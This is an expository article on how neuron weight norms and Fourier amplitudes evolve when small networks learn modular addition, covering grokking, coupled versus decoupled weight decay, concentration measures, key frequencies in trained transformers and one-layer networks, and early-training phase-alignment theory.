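# How neuron weight norms grow at key Fourier frequencies when networks learn modular addition

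## Modular addition, grokking and three ways to measure weights

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12, so (9 + 5) mod 12 = 2. Researchers who study how neural networks learn use the same operation as a test problem, usually with a prime number p in place of 12. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and has to output (a + b) mod p. Although the rule is simple, a small network trained on some of the p² possible pairs often memorizes those answers first and gets the remaining pairs right only much later. By then its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have taken the form of sine and cosine waves, and the weights of most hidden neurons follow a wave of a single frequency.

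During training, some neurons' weights grow and others shrink. "Size" here can mean the size of all the weights together, of one neuron's weights, or of one wave inside one neuron. One of these can grow while another shrinks.

### The task and the network

The network never receives a and b as quantities. Each number enters as a separate symbol, a list of p zeros with a single 1 at the number's position (a "one-hot" code), so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4 or that 0 follows p − 1. The simplest network for the job has one hidden layer. Both Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, write it as

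f(a, b) = W σ(U eₐ + V e_b),

where eₐ and e_b are the one-hot codes, U, V and W are tables of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

A hidden neuron has three lists of p weights each: incoming weights u for the first number and v for the second, and outgoing weights w for the possible answers. On the input (a, b), the neuron adds u[a] to v[b], applies σ to the sum, and multiplies the result by w[c] for every candidate answer c. The network sums these contributions over all its neurons to get each candidate's total, or "logit", and outputs the candidate with the highest one. For σ, most experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Theorists favor σ(x) = x² because it makes the algebra exact. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one incoming list for both numbers, so its neurons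 have 2p weights instead of 3p.

These networks are far bigger than the task requires. With p = 113 and 2,000 hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues' network has 678,000 weights for an addition table of 12,769 entries, more than enough to store every training answer separately.

### Grokking and weight decay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report what happens next. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on half of the table for division mod 97. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under a thousand steps. On the other half, there was very little sign of generalization until about 100,000 steps, and accuracy came close to perfect only near a million. They used the name grokking for generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Their use of division makes little difference,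 because division of nonzero numbers mod p has the same table as subtraction mod p − 1 with the symbols renamed, and a network that receives only symbols cannot distinguish the two.

The long delay is partly a result of how the experiments were set up. Power and colleagues found it typical of training sets near the smallest size that allows generalization. With more data, the two accuracy curves are closer together. For the million-step run, they also switched off weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step, to make the delay as visible as possible. Weight decay helped networks generalize more than any other method they tested. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, networks trained with it needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives.

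Grokking does not always require weight decay. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, produced it using plain gradient descent with no regularization. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers that grokked only with weight decay or some other regularizer, and that took much longer when the decay was weak. These results are compatible because the set-ups differ in architecture and optimizer. In many networks weight decay determines how quickly grokking happens, and in some it determines whether the network generalizes at all.

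There are two ways to apply weight decay, and the difference has large effects on individual neurons. In the decoupled form, each step multiplies the weights θ by a factor slightly below one and separately subtracts the gradient step:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − (learning rate) × (gradient of the loss).

The coupled form, also known as L2 regularization, adds the decay term λθ to the gradient before the optimizer processes the sum. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed that the coupled and decoupled forms are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent, up to a change of λ, but not for Adam. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists gradient descent with momentum as another exception. Adam, which most grokking experiments use, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that all weights move at similar speeds.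 Under coupled decay, it divides the decay term as well.

Under Adam with a coupled decay of 0.001, two weights that both equal 1 can shrink at very different rates. If the loss gradient on the first is typically 0.1, the decay term is about a hundredth of the sum of the two terms. It is still about a hundredth after Adam's division, so the pull toward zero is weak. If the loss gradient on the second is typically 0.0001, the decay term is ten times larger than the gradient, and the weight moves toward zero at nearly the full speed of an Adam step. Decoupled decay, as in AdamW, would have shrunk both weights by the same fraction. Coupled decay under Adam therefore shrinks weights faster when they receive little gradient, and a neuron whose weights all receive little gradient can fade out entirely.

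This also means that decay strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a decay of 1, while Wang and colleagues used Adam with coupled decay of 0.001 or less. Wang and colleagues report that AdamW generally reproduces their Adam results when its decay is about 1,000 times larger, so their setting is not a thousand times weaker.

### Waves in the weights

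Take one of a neuron's lists, say w[0], w[1], …, w[p − 1], and plot it against position. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as a constant plus (p − 1)/2 waves:

w[j] = α₀ + Σₖ αₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes as j goes once round the circle. The amplitude αₖ is the height of the wave, and the phase φₖ is its sideways shift. This decomposition loses no information. It replaces the p weights with one constant and (p − 1)/2 pairs of amplitude and phase, which is also p numbers. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. At the start of training, when the weights are random, a neuron's weights contain some of every frequency.

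Multiplying the list by the cosine of frequency k and summing gives one total, and doing the same with the sine gives another. αₖ is 2/p times the square root of the sum of their squares. Some papers instead use complex coefficients ŵₖ, with |ŵₖ| = pαₖ/2, and each magnitude appears twice, at k and p − k. This duplication explains the extra factors of 2 in several formulas below.

Waves help with addition because of how they pile up at the output. Suppose the logit of a candidate answer c is a sum, over a few frequencies k, of

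cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1. When c is wrong, the cosines take different values at different frequencies and largely cancel. With p = 7 and all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and each wrong answer scores −0.5. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. A handful of frequencies is enough even for large p. For example, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered at p = 113 relies on five. The few frequencies that a trained network's answers depend on are called key frequencies.

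Gromov wrote down exact weights that produce such a sum. One neuron has incoming waves u[a] = cos(2πka/p + φ₁) and v[b] = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂), an outgoing wave w[c] = cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), and an activation σ that squares its input. Squaring u[a] + v[b] yields, among other terms, a wave in a + b with shift φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying this wave by the outgoing wave produces the term ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the shifts cancel and the neuron adds to the peak at the right answer. This relation between the shifts is called phase alignment. The square also produces unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b, but their shifts vary from neuron to neuron, so they average out across a wide layer. Accordingly, Gromov found that the constructed solution gets more accurate as the layer gets wider.

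### Total norm, neuron norm, frequency amplitude

The coarsest measurement is the total weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights in the network. Nanda and colleagues plot the sum without taking the root. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) counts the embedding and two weight matrices but not the biases, the constant offsets that some networks add at each neuron.

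A neuron norm is the length of one hidden neuron's weight vector, but conventions vary more on which weights to include. Wang and colleagues join the neuron's three lists into one vector, covering both incoming and outgoing weights, and take its length. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) count only the outgoing weights, because a neuron with small outgoing weights has little effect on the output whatever it computes. Both definitions are defensible, but they are different quantities.

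The finest of the measurements is the frequency amplitude, the αₖ of a single wave within a single neuron's list.

All of these are connected. The square of a wave averages half its squared height over full cycles, so a wave of amplitude α over p positions has squared norm

pα²/2.

(This is what He and colleagues encode when they define the amplitude as √(2/p) times the length of the neuron's two Fourier coefficients at that frequency.) Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, which means that their squared norms simply add:

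‖w‖² = pα₀² + (p/2) Σₖ αₖ².

Summing this over a neuron's lists gives its squared neuron norm, and summing the squared neuron norms gives the squared total norm of a one-hidden-layer network, excluding biases. The total can therefore fall because minor frequencies fade inside neurons, because whole neurons shrink, or for both reasons, and the total alone doesn't show which.

Because of the factor p, a wave of amplitude 1 has norm 7.5 when p = 113 but 3.4 when p = 23. Neuron norms from experiments with different p therefore need a correction before they can be compared, while amplitudes can be compared directly.

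Wang and colleagues also split the growth of a neuron's norm into two parts. For a neuron with weight vector θ, under idealized continuous training with the learning rate set to one,

½ d‖θ‖²/dt = −⟨θ, ∇L⟩ − λ‖θ‖².

The first term, the drive, is positive when descending the loss gradient ∇L would lengthen the vector. The second is weight decay. A neuron grows only while its drive exceeds its decay, and since decay is proportional to squared norm, larger neurons need more drive to stay the same size. The equation is exact for gradient flow but only approximate for Adam, which rescales each weight's step.

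Four of the studies that track norms differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| Study | Network | p | Weight decay | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer, 512 hidden neurons | 113 | decoupled, 1 | sum of all squared weights |
| He and colleagues | one hidden layer, 512 neurons | 23 | decoupled, 2 | all weights together |
| Wang and colleagues | one hidden layer, 2,000 neurons | 113 | coupled, up to 0.001 | each neuron, incoming and outgoing |
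| Sager and colleagues | two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 31 | coupled, 0.001 | each neuron, outgoing only |

### Measures of concentration

Norms and amplitudes measure size. Other measures describe how evenly a given amount of weight is spread across the frequencies in a neuron or the neurons in a layer.

Within a neuron, the dominant frequency is the one with the largest amplitude, and neurons that share a dominant frequency form a frequency cluster. Frequency concentration is the share of the neuron's squared weight that lies at the dominant frequency. Wang and colleagues compute it for each list as

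ρ = 2|ŵ_τ|² / Σₖ |ŵₖ|², with k running from 1 to p − 1,

where τ is the dominant frequency. In terms of amplitudes this is just α_τ² divided by the sum of all αₖ², with the constant α₀ left out. A pure wave gives 1.

The inverse participation ratio is a close relative, which physicists use to describe how localized a wave is. Doshi and colleagues define it for a list with Fourier coefficients ŵₖ as

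IPR = Σₖ |ŵₖ|⁴ / (Σₖ |ŵₖ|²)²,

and average it over the neuron's three lists. It runs from 1/p, when every coefficient is equally large, up to 1, when a single one holds everything. If sₖ is the share of squared weight at frequency k, the ratio is the sum of the squared shares. That makes it sensitive to something frequency concentration ignores. A neuron with shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has concentration 0.5 and inverse participation ratio 0.5. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 the concentration is still 0.5, but the ratio drops to 0.375, because the minor weight is more scattered. There is a trap in the bookkeeping. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the value 1 for exact periodic weights, which is right only if the coefficients at k and p − k count as one. Counted separately, they would give a pure cosine the value ½.

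Both measures are ratios, so they don't depend on how large a neuron's weights are. A neuron whose weights have shrunk to nearly zero can still have a concentration of 0.95.

For a whole weight matrix, several papers use the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income inequality. Sort n values from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ; then

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all n values are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one is nonzero. Nanda and colleagues apply it to the norms of a matrix's Fourier components. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) applies it to the squared norms of the embedding's components, excluding the constant. Squaring exaggerates inequality, so the two papers' values are not directly comparable. Here the coefficient measures whether the matrix as a whole uses few frequencies, not whether each neuron does. If every neuron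 carries one pure wave and all frequencies are equally represented, the layer's Gini coefficient is near 0, while each neuron's inverse participation ratio is near 1. He and colleagues trained networks close to this description.

The last measure concerns the spread of weight among neurons. For n neurons with norms a₁ to aₙ, Sager and colleagues use the participation ratio

PR = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (n Σⱼ aⱼ²),

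which is 1 when all the norms are equal and 1/n when only one neuron has any weight. Multiplying by n gives the effective neuron count, the number of equally strong neurons that would produce the same ratio. The name is unfortunately close to the inverse participation ratio, and the two point in opposite directions: a high participation ratio means that weight is spread over many neurons, a high inverse participation ratio that it sits at few frequencies.

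### A hundred neurons

The total norm of a layer can fall while the norms of a few neurons grow. In an invented example, a layer has 100 neurons, each with norm 2. The sum of squares is 100 × 4 = 400, and the effective neuron count is 100. After further training, two neurons have norm 8 and the other 98 have norm 0.2. The sum of squares is now 2 × 64 + 98 × 0.04, or about 132. It has fallen by two thirds, and its square root, the total norm, has fallen from 20 to 11.5. A plot of the sum would look like steady shrinkage, even though the norms of two neurons have quadrupled and those neurons hold 97% of the remaining squared weight.

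The effective neuron count is 35.6² / 131.9, or about 9.6. This reflects the concentration, but it is well above two, the number of neurons that stand out, because the formula sums plain norms, and 98 norms of 0.2 add up to more than two norms of 8. A simple threshold doesn't reliably fix this. Sager and colleagues class a neuron as nearly unused when its norm is below a tenth of the layer's mean. The mean here is 0.356, so none of the 98 neurons with norms of 0.2 would qualify. It is safer to look at the full distribution of norms than at any one summary of it.

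In this example all the pruning happens between neurons. Pruning inside a neuron affects the norm differently. For example, a neuron of norm 2 might have 60% of its squared weight at its dominant frequency. If the minor frequencies disappear and the dominant one stays the same, the norm falls from 2 to 1.55. If the dominant wave grows just enough to make up the loss, the norm stays at 2, even though frequency concentration has risen from 0.6 to 1 and the neuron now carries a clean wave. Neuron norms therefore measure pruning between neurons well, but only the amplitudes properly show pruning inside them.

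### Where norms mislead

Even when comparing neurons, a larger norm doesn't necessarily mean greater importance. ReLU satisfies σ(cx) = cσ(x) for any positive c, so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, if a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms are both 3 and c = 3, the incoming norm becomes 9 and the outgoing norm becomes 1. The outgoing norm falls to a third of its original value, while the squared norm of all the neuron's weights rises from 18 to 82.

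Weight decay reduces this problem in practice. Rescaling leaves the product of the two norms unchanged, and for a fixed product the sum of squares is smallest when the norms are equal, so under ordinary gradient descent decay pushes a ReLU neuron's norms toward equality. Coupled decay under Adam does not guarantee this, so Sager and colleagues, who use it with ReLU neurons, supplement the outgoing norms with two other measures. They multiply each neuron's outgoing norm by its average activation, a product that rescaling does not change. They also delete each neuron in turn and record how much the logit of the correct answer changes. The problem also depends on the activation function. With σ(x) = x² the compensating factor on the outgoing side is c² instead of c, and GELU, which Wang and colleagues use, permits no exact rescaling.

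In the one-hidden-layer network, a neuron has one incoming weight for each number from 0 to p − 1, so we can take a Fourier transform over those numbers. A transformer first turns each number into an embedding, a vector of 128 coordinates in the model of Nanda and colleagues, and its hidden neurons have one incoming weight per coordinate. The coordinates have no natural order, so a Fourier transform over them is meaningless. To get weights indexed by number, we have to multiply matrices together. On the output side, Nanda and colleagues multiply the neurons' outgoing weights by the unembedding, the matrix that converts internal vectors into logits. The product W_L = W_U W_out has 113 entries per neuron, one for each possible answer, and separates cleanly by frequency. On the input side, the attention layer sits between the embedding and the neurons, and its mixing weights vary with a and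 b, so no single fixed product of matrices exactly maps numbers to neuron inputs.

Weight decay acts on W_U and W_out separately, but each neuron's outgoing wave comes from their product, so its amplitudes can stay fixed while the neuron's raw outgoing norm changes. For example, if W_U doubles and W_out halves, every neuron's outgoing amplitudes stay the same, but its raw outgoing norm halves.

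## What finished networks show: neurons grouped by frequency

Nanda and colleagues analyzed one of their 512-neuron transformers for p = 113 in detail. They had trained it on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. By the end of training, its predictions on the other 70% were almost all correct.

### Five key frequencies in a transformer

For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a single frequency k accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation across all pairs (a, b). The fit for each neuron uses whichever frequency works best, and combines cosines and sines of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p with products of any two of these.

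That test concerns activations, but the outgoing weights give the same grouping. Nanda and colleagues sorted the 433 neurons by best-fitting frequency and looked at each cluster's columns in the neuron-to-output matrix W_L. Each cluster's columns have large components only at the cluster's own frequency. For example, the outgoing weights of the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 cluster have negligible components at the other 55 frequencies.

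The five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Representing a wave with an arbitrary shift takes one cosine and one sine, so the five frequencies give ten directions. These ten directions reproduce W_L with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

Each of the five frequencies scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one, and the other frequencies lower the scores of those wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), and it takes a third frequency, 52, to lower its total score.

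The paper's plots of norm against frequency are easy to misread. For each frequency k, Nanda and colleagues take the component of every neuron's outgoing weights at k and combine all 512 neurons:

Nₖ = √(Σⱼ |ŵⱼₖ|²), with j running over the neurons.

Each point is therefore a norm over the whole layer at one frequency, not the norm of an individual neuron. A value of 10 could come from a hundred neurons with a component of 1 each, or from one neuron with a component of 10. The embedding plot works the same way, with the 128 embedding coordinates in place of the neurons.

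The published numbers suggest, roughly, that a typical neuron at frequency 14 contributes nearly twice as much as a typical neuron in the other four clusters. In the network's output, the wave in a + b has a size of about 44 at frequency 14, 42 at 35, 45 at 41, 67 at 42 and 64 at 52. But the cluster at 14 has less than half the average of 97 neurons in the other clusters. The estimate assumes that the 79 neurons that fit no frequency well add little. Individual neurons in this network may therefore differ considerably in strength, but the plots don't show whether they do.

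### A frequency with norm and almost no use

The embedding has clear norm at six frequencies, but only five of them are key frequencies. The attention heads pass only these five to the neurons in any quantity, and W_L has no significant component at the sixth. Selecting key frequencies by embedding norm alone would therefore include one too many.

It is odd that this sixth frequency survived. PyTorch's AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so these settings remove 0.1% of every weight per step. A component that received no gradient would halve about every 700 steps and vanish long before step 40,000. The sixth frequency presumably still had a slight effect on the loss, but Nanda and colleagues do not identify one.

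To check which frequencies matter, the researchers decomposed the logits into waves in a and b and deleted chosen frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In a similar test on the neurons' activations, keeping only the ten directions that W_L uses halved the loss. Keeping everything except those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

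The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero. The evidence lies in the contrast between the five frequencies that carry the whole computation and the other 51, which carry slight noise. These deletions act on activations and logits, so they show that the sixth frequency contributes nothing to the answer, but they do not test the effect of removing it from the embedding.

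In networks with p = 31, Sager and colleagues ranked the input frequencies by total squared weight in the first layer. They then kept or removed the top few and compared the results with those for the same number of randomly chosen frequencies. The networks relied on a small set of high-ranking frequencies, so norm was a good guide to importance there. This makes the unused sixth frequency look like an exception, but that frequency still shows why importance shouldn't be read directly off a norm plot.

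### Networks that keep every frequency

Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers with the same settings but different random seeds, and each ended up with three or four key frequencies. The choice of frequencies looks arbitrary. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

He and colleagues found a quite different pattern in their 512-neuron ReLU network for p = 23, which they trained on all 529 pairs. They report using no weight decay in these runs. Every neuron's incoming and outgoing weights follow a single cosine almost perfectly, even more closely than in the transformer. But all 11 available frequencies are present, with about 47 neurons at each. The amplitudes are also nearly equal across neurons, so the neuron norms are nearly equal too, and the effective neuron count must be close to the full 512.

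Within each cluster, the phases are spread evenly around the circle. The outgoing phase is twice the incoming phase, as is usual in a network that uses one incoming list for both numbers. He et al. showed the effect of the even spread by swapping the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when |x|, x² or eˣ replaced ReLU, but dropped to about 4% with x or x³, no better than chance among 23 answers. This happens because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel across the cluster when neurons with evenly spread phases have similar amplitudes. They would cancel less well in a cluster with a few very large neurons, so the network depends partly on equal norms.

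Keeping every frequency also directly lowers the loss. He and colleagues calculated the exact logits for an idealized network with squared activation. When p = 23 and the inputs are 3 and 7, the right answer, 10, scores 10.5 in their units. The wrong answers 6 and 14, each double one of the inputs, score 4.75, and all others score −1. They then set the weights of 128-neuron networks by hand, with a fixed strength per neuron, and varied the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. These results suggest that a network with room for all the frequencies gains nothing by dropping some.

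*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a second example, a one-hidden-layer network with 1,024 neurons trained on every input pair for addition mod 15. Each neuron converged to a single frequency, and the neurons were spread evenly over all the nonzero frequencies. Networks that add modulo p therefore do not always have a small set of key frequencies.

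Neurons trained on modular addition do not always settle on a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) finds an exception in a network with just one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay. This is an extreme case, since one neuron cannot solve the task, but it means that training a neuron on this table is not always enough to produce the clean waves seen in wide networks.

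### Why the number of frequencies differs

The transformer and the network with p = 23 differ in width relative to p, training data and weight decay, any of which could explain the gap. The one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) help separate these explanations. They were trained with p = 97 on 30% of the pairs, using the same optimizer, learning rate and weight decay as the transformer.

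| Study | Network | p | Neurons per available frequency | Share of pairs in training | Weight decay | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | 113 | 9 | 30% | 1 | 5 of 56 |
| He and colleagues | one hidden layer | 23 | 47 | 100% | none | 11 of 11 |
| Swaroop | one hidden layer | 97 | 5 | 30% | 1 | roughly even over all 48 |

Width doesn't explain the gap. A network with 47 neurons per frequency has much more room to use every frequency than one with nine, but Swaroop's networks have only about five and still use the whole range. Limited data doesn't explain it either, since Swaroop's networks saw the same share of pairs as the transformer. Nanda and colleagues also trained transformers on larger shares, from 40% to 90% of the pairs, and these had between two and five key frequencies, with no clear trend.

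Weight decay probably matters inside the transformer. When Nanda and colleagues replaced it with dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training, the networks that generalized had five to nine key frequencies. Their embeddings were much less concentrated, with Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 in most of the runs with varied data. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks had not trained long enough and that dropout requires redundancy. But a weight decay of 1 did not reduce Swaroop's networks to a few frequencies.

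The remaining explanation is the architecture, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. In a one-hidden-layer network, every neuron has its own weights for every number. Weight decay penalizes each neuron's weights separately, so two neurons don't reduce the penalty by using the same frequency. In the transformer, all neurons read from one embedding and write through one unembedding matrix, and decay acts on each matrix separately. The least total squared weight that can produce a given matrix product is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions. Suppose the product has ten equally strong directions, enough for five frequencies. Spreading the product's squared norm over the 112 directions that all 56 frequencies need would raise the minimum total squared weight by a factor of √11.2, or about 3.3. Decay would then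 favor a few frequencies in a transformer but not in a one-hidden-layer network.

The networks of Sager and colleagues fit this account. They rely on few frequencies, and because they have two hidden layers, the second layer's neurons share the first layer's weights. However, Wang and colleagues argue that in a one-hidden-layer network, weight decay sets a threshold that a frequency must cross to persist, so strong enough decay might reduce the number of frequencies without any shared matrix. A direct test would be to add a learned embedding to Swaroop's network and change nothing else.

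### Square waves and pruned frequencies

Swaroop also found that the incoming weights in these networks are close to square waves rather than cosines. In most neurons they take roughly two values, one positive and one negative, with intermediate values only near the points where the sign changes. The pattern appeared at every modulus tested, from 61 to 149, and at every width that solved the task, but not with GELU, SiLU, tanh or squared activations.

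A square wave is not a single-frequency wave. If it alternates between A and −A, its Fourier series is

(4A/π) [cos x − (1/3) cos 3x + (1/5) cos 5x − …].

The average of the squared square wave is A². The first cosine has amplitude 4A/π and therefore an average square of 8A²/π². The base frequency therefore holds 8/π² of the power, or about 81%. The remaining 19% lies at odd multiples of the base: 9% at three times the base frequency, 3.2% at five times, 1.7% at seven times, and so on down. (This treats the wave as continuous, which is close enough at p = 97.)

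On a spectrum modulo p, the odd multiples of a square wave's base frequency can appear at seemingly unrelated frequencies. Suppose the base frequency is 20 and p = 97. Three times 20 is 60, and since frequencies k and p − k are the same wave, the third harmonic appears at 97 − 60 = 37. Five times 20 is 100, which wraps round to 3. The seventh harmonic is at 43 and the ninth at 14. The neuron seems to have a main frequency of 20 and some unrelated frequencies at 37, 3, 43 and 14, although they all belong to the same square wave. Because 97 is prime, every one of the 48 frequencies is an odd multiple of 20 modulo 97, when k and 97 − k count as the same frequency.

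This complicates the idea that training prunes a neuron's minor frequencies. A perfect square wave has a frequency concentration of only 0.81 out of a possible 1, and its inverse participation ratio, with k and p − k counted as one, is exactly 2/3. A neuron with these scores may have nothing left to prune. A neuron whose weights sharpen from a cosine into a square wave loses concentration, because the third harmonic grows from zero to a third of the base amplitude. To decide whether leftover weight is residue from memorization, one first has to subtract the odd multiples of the base frequency in their expected proportions.

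Real neurons' weights fall between a cosine and a square wave. In Swaroop's wider networks, the third harmonic had about 0.22 times the base amplitude (roughly 5% of the base power) and the fifth about 0.07 times (0.5%). In an ideal square wave, the amplitude ratios are 0.33 and 0.20. The harmonics seem to help a little. In networks built by hand with 64 ReLU neurons, accuracy was 44% with square incoming waves and 37% with cosines. With 256 neurons, it was 98.5% and 97.9%. In the trained networks, replacing the learned weights with either kind of ideal wave gave over 99.9% accuracy.

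He et al. also used ReLU but report cosines, though they saw weak harmonics appear in neurons that started training with a single pure frequency. Their network differs from Swaroop's in modulus, data, weight decay and the use of one incoming list. No run isolates which of these differences turns cosines into near-square waves.

The transformer's key frequency 42 is three times its key frequency 14, but it is not just an overtone of 14. The 44 neurons in the cluster at 14 have no appreciable outgoing weight at 42, and 42 has its own neurons. Five frequencies drawn at random from 56 would include such a pair about 30% of the time.

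Pruning between neurons is easier to see in a finished network. About 23 of the 256 neurons in Swaroop's ReLU networks had no clear periodic structure. These neurons had smaller outgoing norms than the rest and were barely used, since silencing them changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average over 15 seeds. The activation function makes a large difference. With squared activation, about 47% of the neurons had incoming weights of practically zero, while none did with ReLU. Excluding these neurons did not change accuracy. He et al. likewise found that squared activation often leaves a few neurons dominant and the others underdeveloped.

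### What the end state cannot show

Several training histories could produce a neuron whose final weights form one clean wave. Its dominant frequency might have been the largest from the first step, or become the largest only after memorization. Its minor frequencies might have grown and then decayed, or never grown at all. In each case, the neuron's weight norm could have risen, fallen or stayed level.

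Swaroop saved each network when its training accuracy first reached 99%. At that point, accuracy on held-out pairs was zero, and in the three ReLU runs examined for this, no neuron passed the threshold for periodic structure. Swaroop then built a new network from ideal waves with equal amplitudes, using each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases. This network got 85% of the held-out pairs right, while a version with the learned amplitudes and biases got only 55%. For finished networks, both versions got 99.9%. Much of the information about frequencies and phases was therefore in place by the end of memorization, while the amplitudes and biases still needed training, though this order can't be seen from the equal amplitudes of a finished network.

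## Theory: why one frequency grows in a neuron while others fade

In Swaroop's networks, much of what determines each neuron's frequency is settled early in training. This stage is easier to analyze because the equations of training are much simpler while all the weights are still small. Swaroop and colleagues derived these simplified equations for a one-hidden-layer network with squared activation, trained on the full addition table without weight decay. Wang and colleagues derived a similar set with weight decay.

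### How a single wave grows

The analysis starts with a neuron that carries only one frequency k. It applies the same incoming weights, u[j] = α cos(ωj + φ), to both input numbers and has outgoing weights w[j] = β cos(ωj + ψ), where ω = 2πk/p. The amplitudes are α and β, and the phases are φ and ψ.

When the weights are small, the logits are small too. One of He and colleagues' simulations has p = 23, 512 neurons and starting amplitudes of 0.02. At the start, no two logits can differ by more than about 0.03, so the network gives every answer a probability close to 1/23, whatever the inputs. While this holds, each neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights, because the other neurons can affect it only by changing the probabilities, which have hardly changed yet.

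The gradient step for an outgoing weight w[c] then has a simple form. Add up the neuron's activation, (u[a] + u[b])², over the p pairs whose sum is c, and subtract the average of this total over all answers. When we expand the square, the terms u[a]² and u[b]² give the same total for every c, because a and b each run once through all p numbers. The subtraction removes them and leaves 2u[a]u[b]. A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the sum of their angles plus half the cosine of the difference. The sum of the angles is fixed, since a + b = c, while the difference runs round the whole circle and cancels. The result is a push on w[c] of

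pα² cos(ωc + 2φ).

This is a wave of the same frequency with twice the incoming phase. If the outgoing wave already has the phase 2φ, the push simply makes it taller. If it is off by an angle D = 2φ − ψ, a share cos D of the push changes its height and a share sin D turns it. The same calculation for the incoming weights completes the system, with a prime for the rate of change over time:

α′ = 2pαβ cos D

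β′ = pα² cos D

D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The angle D is the misalignment, and D = 0 is the phase alignment seen in finished networks. (He and colleagues' main text twice prints a minus sign inside the bracket of the third equation, but the plus sign in their appendix is right. The incoming phase turns at the rate −2pβ sin D and the outgoing phase at pα²/β × sin D, and subtracting the second from twice the first gives a plus.)

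Under the third equation, D moves toward zero from either side unless it starts at exactly 180°, where it stays. A random start practically never gives that value.

Two quantities stay constant during training, α² − 2β² and α²β sin D. Because the second is constant, sin D can fall only if the amplitudes rise. A little growth is enough to align the phases, so they line up before most of the growth happens. If both amplitudes start equal and the misalignment D starts at 90°, D has dropped to about 6° by the time β has grown 1.8-fold.

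For a wave that starts more than 90° out, cos D is negative and both amplitudes shrink at first. Starting from 150° with equal amplitudes, α falls to about 0.75 of its initial value and β to 0.88 by the time D reaches 90°. He and colleagues proved that the amplitudes then reverse this decline and return to their initial values when D is 30°. From there the wave behaves exactly like one that started at 30°, so in these equations a bad initial phase delays the wave's growth but doesn't prevent it.

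### Why the frequencies do not mix

A real neuron starts with all (p − 1)/2 frequencies at once, so the product u[a]u[b] also contains cross terms, such as a wave of frequency 3 in a times a wave of frequency 5 in b. With b = c − a, that product splits into two waves in a, of frequencies 2 and 8, and each sums to zero over the p values of a. In general, the sum is zero unless the two frequencies are equal. Each frequency therefore follows its own three equations, independently of the others.

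The cancellation needs the complete table. If some pairs are missing, the sums have gaps, and each frequency leaks a little into the others.

Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion without assuming in advance that waves matter. If we fix a, the answer is always b moved a places round the circle, so the data enter the gradient as shifts. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, with a new phase, and waves are the only patterns that every shift preserves in this way. A gradient built from shifts can make a wave taller or turn it, but it can't convert it into another frequency. (The same reasoning predicts different patterns for other operations, such as XOR.)

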